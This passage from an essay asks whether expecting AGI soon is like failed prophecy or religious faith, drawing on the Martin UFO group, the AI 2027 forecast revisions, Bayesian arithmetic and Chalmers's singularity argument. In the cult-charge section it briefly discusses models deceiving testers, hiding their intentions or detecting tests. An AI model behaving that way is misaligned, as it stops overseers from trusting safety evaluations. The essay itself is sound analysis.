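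The researchers had also become part of what they were observing. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that they and their paid observers made up a third of the group. One observer invented a dream about a flood, and Martin took it as confirmation. Martin considered Riecken, or "Brother Henry", specially favoured by God. When no saucer came, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. "I've cut every bridge," Laughead told him. "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

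Laughead's answer is a good description of why someone might refuse to give up a belief, but he gave it to a psychologist who was looking for such an explanation and had just asked him for one.

Kelly also found that the belief didn't last. The group soon broke up. Martin went on receiving messages from space for decades, under the name Sister Thedra, and acquired new followers. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the predicted flood or its cancellation. Earlier researchers had looked for a surge in recruiting after failed prophecies among Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, and hadn't found one.

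Kelly's case against the book is strong, but he overstates one part of it. He writes that Martin recanted, citing her 1955 statement to a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested that their spirits had been lifted. That sounds more like redefining the event than admitting a mistake. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prediction failed. They seem to have kept their worldview even after giving up the prediction.

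Gulyas also thinks the flaws weaken cognitive dissonance theory less than Kelly suggests. Decades of laboratory work also support the theory, though that evidence has problems too. In a 2024 study, 39 laboratories repeated a standard experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Participants' opinions shifted, as the theory predicts, but they shifted just as much when participants had little choice about writing the essay, which the theory doesn't predict.

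Groups do not reliably survive when a prediction fails to come true by its date. The religious scholar J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that they generally do, partly because members may not see a failure in the physical world as a spiritual one, as The Journalist's Resource summarises it. Kelly (2025) disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. Of the five groups Melton used as cases, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. Scholars are more likely to study groups that survived, because they cannot visit those that no longer exist.

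The same bias affects what audiences hear about AGI. A speaker who loses faith after a predicted date passes will probably stop giving talks about AGI, so the remaining speakers will tend to be those who kept believing. That can make believers in general look more stubborn than they are. Martin's group also doesn't prove that people who expect AGI in 2027 will believe more fervently in 2028 if it hasn't arrived.

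### Is AGI a conspiracy theory?

Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an MIT Technology Review article. He finds that believers think magically, search for hidden truths and wish for transcendence. In his view, the idea serves powerful companies and their leaders, and draws enormous amounts of money and talent away from more tangible problems. He also thinks it distorts people's sense of the real risks and encourages complacency about difficult global problems by suggesting that a future machine will solve them.

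Heaven also thinks believers adjust the belief too easily to fit new results. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many enthusiasts, they postponed their predicted dates for AGI and looked forward to the next model rather than conclude that AGI was out of reach.

A conspiracy theory normally involves powerful people plotting in secret, whereas AI companies announce at press conferences that they plan to build AGI. Heaven concedes that the analogy between AGI and a conspiracy theory is imperfect, and his main point is that believers can explain away anything. That is a fair criticism of someone who predicts AGI "soon" whatever happens. The charge that AGI has diverted money from better causes needs more support, because investors would probably have bought other shares instead of building hospitals. Talent is a better example, because a good programmer who trains chatbots isn't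 working on hospital software.

His account of GPT-5 doesn't fit everyone who changed their predicted date for AGI. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) appeared two weeks after the release. Earlier that year, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant models handling eight-hour tasks by then on METR's measure. GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. He calculated that the length of task had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress was therefore perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the jump he had thought possible. Greenblatt didn't give up on AGI either, but he updated his forecast by comparing a task length he had considered plausible with the measured one, and readers can check both figures.

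### A forecaster who moves his date

Kokotajlo is a good comparison with Martin because he has changed his dates more publicly than almost anyone. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In November 2025, they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a bit less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is well after it. Kokotajlo was already giving 2028 as his median when the scenario came out, which suggests that the note wasn't an attempt to redefine the prediction. Still, it was predictable that readers would take the year in the title as the prediction.

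In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with events. The measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace they had described. It is easy to work out what that does to the dates. The scenario has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace,

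21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

This puts the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected even those dates to be somewhat early, because growth in computing power and staff was likely to slow. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a more flattering figure of 75%, but they thought it a worse guide and put it second. By July more data had come in, and they raised the main figure to about 75%.

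Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier. In April, he and his colleagues brought forward their date for automated coding, gave their reasons, and reminded readers that they had promised to update "in both directions". In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, then moved his forecast to 2027 because of METR's inspection of Anthropic.

The direction of these changes matters, because someone who uses evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which way his next change will go. In symbols,

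P(today) = the average of P(next year), over everything he might learn by then

A forecaster who expects to be less confident next year already has a reason to be less confident now. Someone whose predicted date for AGI slips by a year every year breaks this rule, because the next delay is predictable. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later, though such large swings suggest he was overconfident at least once.

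He also differs from Martin in inviting other people to check his work. When the flood didn't come, Martin's followers got the explanation from a message that only she could receive. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written their November forecast quickly and might have made errors, and they asked readers to correct them.

That forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters could say that people prevented it. That explanation would be more acceptable than Martin's claim that the flood was cancelled, because the forecasters stated the condition in advance and outsiders can see whether companies or governments slowed down. The forecast would be easier to score if they said how long a pause has to last to count as substantial.

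## Does calling the belief religious show that it is false?

People who call belief in AGI a religion usually mean it as a criticism. The strongest version is that the story about superintelligence has the same plot as stories people have told for more than two thousand years, in which the world is about to end and a better one will follow. All the earlier stories were wrong. This one gives believers purpose, company and sometimes a way out of death, so they have reasons besides evidence to accept it. On this view, a politician who hears the story should draw conclusions only about the people telling it, not about the future.

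Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes close to this. The essay finds six stages in old prophecies and matches each to something people say about AI:

1. *A bad present*: bodies die and minds are limited.
2. *A prophecy*: AI will free people from both problems.
3. *Tribulation*: people lose their jobs and society is upended.
4. *Mortal danger*: a superintelligence that doesn't share human values could end humanity.
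5. *Rescue*: a brilliant technologist works out how to give it the right values.
6. *Utopia*: there is plenty for everyone, and people live forever as software.

Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and more as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". That follows only if stories with this shape are usually false, and one of Thelot's own examples counts against this. Thelot illustrates the fifth stage with imagined scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to practise changing its path. Hopeful prophecies can also come true. In 1801 Edward Jenner predicted that vaccination would wipe out smallpox, and by 1980 it had.

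The six stages also combine the views of people who disagree. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is necessary for paradise, but Hubinger and Christiano warn of catastrophe because they want to prevent it. Thelot's question about who would be saved is stronger, since only the rich might be able to afford uploading. That question becomes more urgent if the technology is really coming.

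### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and experiments later confirmed it. Similarly, even if Geraci is right that Kurzweil's hopes descend from the Book of Revelation, that origin has no effect on what computers can do.

Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the origin of a belief sometimes does bear on whether it is true. If someone believes a cat is on the mat because she is looking at it in daylight, that is a good reason to think the belief is true. If she believes it because she asked a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, the cat may still be there. A belief's origin is grounds for inferring that it is false only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs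 much more often than true ones. Klement's example is teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but the things people wish for do sometimes happen.

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an idea's origin stops mattering once the evidence is clear enough, but that until then it is sensible to be more suspicious of ideas from a bad source. We can accept a theorem with a computer-checked proof, whatever its discoverer hopes AI will do for humanity. The evidence that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 is not yet that clear, so it is still fair to ask why people believe it.

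### When a believer's confidence is no evidence

Many listeners reason that the people building AI are sure AGI is near, and that the best explanation is that they have seen evidence for it. As Klement points out, a critic can fairly answer this kind of argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. If AI researchers would be just as sure without that evidence, because of their friends, salaries and hopes, then their certainty is no reason to think AGI is near.

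Suppose you give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learn that a certain researcher firmly expects it to. As with company heads' announcements, you apply Bayes' rule by multiplying your odds by the chance that she would believe this if it were true, divided by the chance that she would believe it if it were false.

| How she forms her beliefs | Chance she believes it if it is coming | Chance she believes it if it isn't | Ratio | Your new estimate |
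|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence closely | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Partly follows her hopes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Would believe it regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Anti-reliable | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 5% |

If you put the researcher in the first row and a critic then persuades you that she belongs in the third, your estimate should fall from 31% to 10%, which was your estimate before you heard of her. It should fall below 10% only if she is anti-reliable, meaning that she is more likely to hold the belief if it is false than if it is true.

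By the same arithmetic, five researchers from the first row who reached their views independently would multiply your odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise your estimate to 99%. If four of them copied the fifth, your estimate should stay at 31%. So when AI researchers share houses and go to the same parties, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be, even if each of them is sincere.

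This applies only to the researcher's confidence. If she shows you a test result, you can judge it separately from her confidence, and it is equally strong evidence whether she is a sceptic or believes she will live forever.

### More than two hundred failed apocalypses

Failed predictions of apocalypse are the basis for a reference-class argument, which estimates how likely something is from how often similar things have happened. Thelot's favourite list, on Wikipedia, has more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, so Laplace's rule would give the next prediction about a 1 in 200 chance of coming true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists more recent failed predictions, including those about overpopulation and nuclear war, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

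Warnings about AI can be compared with many classes of cases. Dated predictions of the end of the world have all failed. Warnings that a new product would harm people have often been right, as with asbestos and leaded petrol. Neanderthals died out after a cleverer competitor arrived. Forecasts of AI test scores since 2022 have more often been too low than too high. A critic who chooses the failed doomsday predictions will put the probability of disaster at almost zero, while a believer who chooses the Neanderthals can make it high. It makes more sense to choose cases in which people had similar reasons for their predictions. William Miller calculated his date from the Bible, whereas Hinton's fears come from decades of work on neural networks. Palladium also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be assessed separately.

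The Wikipedia list has another flaw. If someone had correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be left to add it. Survivors will always find that such predictions have failed, whether the danger was tiny or they were lucky. (The list isn't worthless, since many prophets also predicted floods and wars that survivors could have recorded.)

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron recalls a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and replies that they haven't. "Surely" was too strong, but if the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of surviving the 80 years since then would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Civilisation's survival is therefore weak evidence against a 1% annual risk, which most people would find alarming.

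A person's past predictions are also a reference class for judging their new ones. Shariatmadari (2025) notes in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Yudkowsky's mistake is a good reason to give his confidence less weight, but his arguments about AI may be better than his argument about nanotechnology was.

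### Is it a matter of faith?

In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, made a more careful version of the charge. They called believers in the singularity fideists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fideism as the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it. The three compared the singularity with Christian miracles because both are momentous, unseen and remote in time. They looked for a proof, or strong enough evidence, that the singularity would happen and found neither. They concluded that people who expect it are relying on faith, not that it won't happen.

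Critics who call the belief religious are right that human-level AI isn't certain, because the brain might conceivably do something that no ordinary computer can. But hardly anything about the future is certain, so requiring certainty sets too high a standard. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't relying on faith. The criticism does apply to anyone who says that superintelligence is inevitable.

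Vernor Vinge replied that pure proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He noted that his critics had themselves suggested a sign, a machine that could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. Vinge thought the software of 2012 might already be able to do this. Language models now routinely write such programs from descriptions in plain English.

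In *Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong thread, a commenter complained that if the three thought the singularity was probably false, they should simply argue against it. Bringsjord had tried that in a commentary on David Chalmers. He argued that ordinary computers can't create machines of a fundamentally more powerful kind, so AI could never reach superintelligence by designing better machines. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful kind of machine. An ordinary computer may be able to reproduce both a mouse's mind and Einstein's, and perhaps minds far more intelligent than Einstein's. And if human brains use some exotic natural process, engineers might learn to use it too.

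### Chalmers's premises

Anyone who rejects Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has to say which of its three premises is wrong. Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise, that there will be human-level AI within centuries. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

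Each argument has a weak point. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a machine that acts like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem for the evolutionary argument, which is that intelligence may have needed enormous luck to evolve. We wouldn't notice, because anyone who can ask the question lives where intelligence did evolve.

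The second premise, the step beyond human level, needs a method that people can extend. Brain simulation may not be one, because simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer. The third premise, in which machines take over the improving, could fail if the gains shrink. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying the steps gives

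1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

There would be infinitely many improvements, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started.

Nothing in these premises is religious. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument. His article drew twenty-six responses. By his count, about four wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity and seven wholeheartedly rejected it. A critic who thinks that some of the four endorsements came from a longing for heaven would still have to show which premise is wrong.

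Chalmers also has an answer to Thelot's conclusion about policy. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that talk of superintelligence has "clear religious undertones", with its omniscient beings and promises of immortality, but reaches a similar conclusion because the stakes are so high. This argument needs some reason to think that the chance is as high as 1%, which Chalmers tries to give with his premises, because otherwise somebody could use it to demand a hundred researchers for any prophecy.

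### Would a copy of you be you?

The religious comparison is strongest for mind uploading, a promise that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined. Suppose a company scans your brain and runs two copies, A and B. If A is you and B is you, then A and B must be the same person. But they could be talking to each other in different voices about different things. If we avoid this problem by calling them mere copies of you, then a single copy would be a mere copy too, because the company would have made it the same way.

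The systems scientist Francis Heylighen thought this logic too strict for people, who remain themselves even though they change almost completely between birth and adulthood. In his view, continuity matters most, so someone who replaced body parts with electronics one at a time might survive, but someone a computer recreated decades after death would not.

Proudfoot suspects that fear of death helps explain why people like the idea of uploading, but she notes that this doesn't refute the singularity hypothesis any more than it refutes religion. Her argument about copies doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because machines could become superintelligent without anyone surviving inside them. But it does mean that someone who expects AGI to make them immortal needs a philosophical argument as well as a forecast.

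### Replies to the cult charge

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards behaving like a cult unless its members keep resisting. If he is right, cultish behaviour is very weak evidence about whether a group's ideas are true. For example, the Pythagorean theorem is correct even though the Pythagoreans were a secretive sect.

A better complaint is that nothing could ever count against the belief. Internet of Bugs makes this complaint in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, citing the *AI 2027* forecasters' move to later dates. That example no longer works well, because the forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again in response to new measurements.

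The complaint has more force against some arguments for doom. If a model deceives its testers, people who fear AI take this as a sign of danger. If it behaves well, some of them say that it may be hiding its intentions. Both could be true, but the two results can't both make danger more likely. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and an even chance that a test will catch it lying. If catching it would raise your estimate to 30%, then not catching it has to lower your estimate to 10%, because

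0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

Yudkowsky made this point himself in 2007. His example was Earl Warren, who in 1942 took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that they were planning it. By Yudkowsky's own rule, good behaviour in a test that might have exposed a dangerous model is some evidence of safety, though not much if the model could detect the test.

Critics can also attack the case for doom without mentioning religion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains little evidence for the claim in its title. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but readers can check the book themselves. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to make AI want what people want, whether a hostile AI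 would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Answering those questions would do more to show whether the case for doom is right than defining "cult" more precisely.

### Two churches

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the religious comparison to both sides. He described a Church of Singularitarians, who expect superintelligence and fear it will dominate us, and a Church of AItheists, who are certain that true AI is impossible because computers only shuffle symbols. He thought both were mistaken. He complained that the AItheists keep changing what computers supposedly can't do and fail to notice how much computers are changing people's lives.

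Floridi calls belief in the singularity both "irrefutable" and "ludicrously implausible". These descriptions don't fit together well, since evidence that makes a belief implausible counts against it. His best argument is about exponential growth. The Economist had joked that turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would be as big as people within 150 years. Growth of this kind often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, but nobody can tell from the early part how high it will go.

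He also offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, by July 2018. No program did. But he had also written that true AI was "utterly implausible" and that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. Within nine years of his deadline, GPT-4.5 had fooled most judges in a five-minute Turing test and Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

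Those results might not change his mind. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi describes AI as successful agency without intelligence, so he can accept any achievement and still deny that the machine is intelligent. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "intelligent", but it gives no reason to expect that machines will stop improving. A sceptic who treats every failure as proof that AGI is far off, and every success as mere computation, breaks the same rule as someone who finds danger in every test result. That sceptic's confidence belongs in the third row of the table and shouldn't change anyone's estimate either.

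Kevin Kelly, who is a Christian, rejects both the AI heaven and the AI hell. He told Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems. He also thinks people recognise a singularity only afterwards, as with the invention of language, and that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off. The second claim is mathematically true, because any stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape as any other once it is rescaled. Feeling close to take-off is therefore not evidence of being close to it.

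Kelly is right that the outcomes in between deserve much of the probability. AI could take over most office work, for instance, without curing cancer or ending war. But a moderate forecast can still be wrong. In the spring of 1914, a moderate would have expected Europe to carry on much as before, and the First World War began that summer.

### After the proofs of 2026

When Bringsjord and his colleagues compared the singularity with miracles in 2012, "unseen" was a fair description, because no machine had anything like general ability. Today anyone can give a language model a new problem and see how it responds, and mathematicians can study AI-generated proofs that people had failed to find for decades. Someone who expects AGI soon may still be overconfident, but they are now reasoning from things that other people can observe, so the charge of pure faith is much weaker than it was.

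These achievements strongly support Chalmers's first premise and, at least in mathematics, part of his second. They support the third much less, because proving a theorem is not the same as designing a better machine. They also don't establish a date, since nobody knows how long it will take machines to progress from work on the Riemann hypothesis to running an office well.

They are even weaker evidence for salvation. Ending scarcity would depend on who owns the machines, ending ageing would take years of experiments on living bodies, and Proudfoot's question about copies can't be settled by a theorem about prime numbers. Doom is also unproved. The break-in at Hugging Face is a real reason for worry, but it was far from a takeover.
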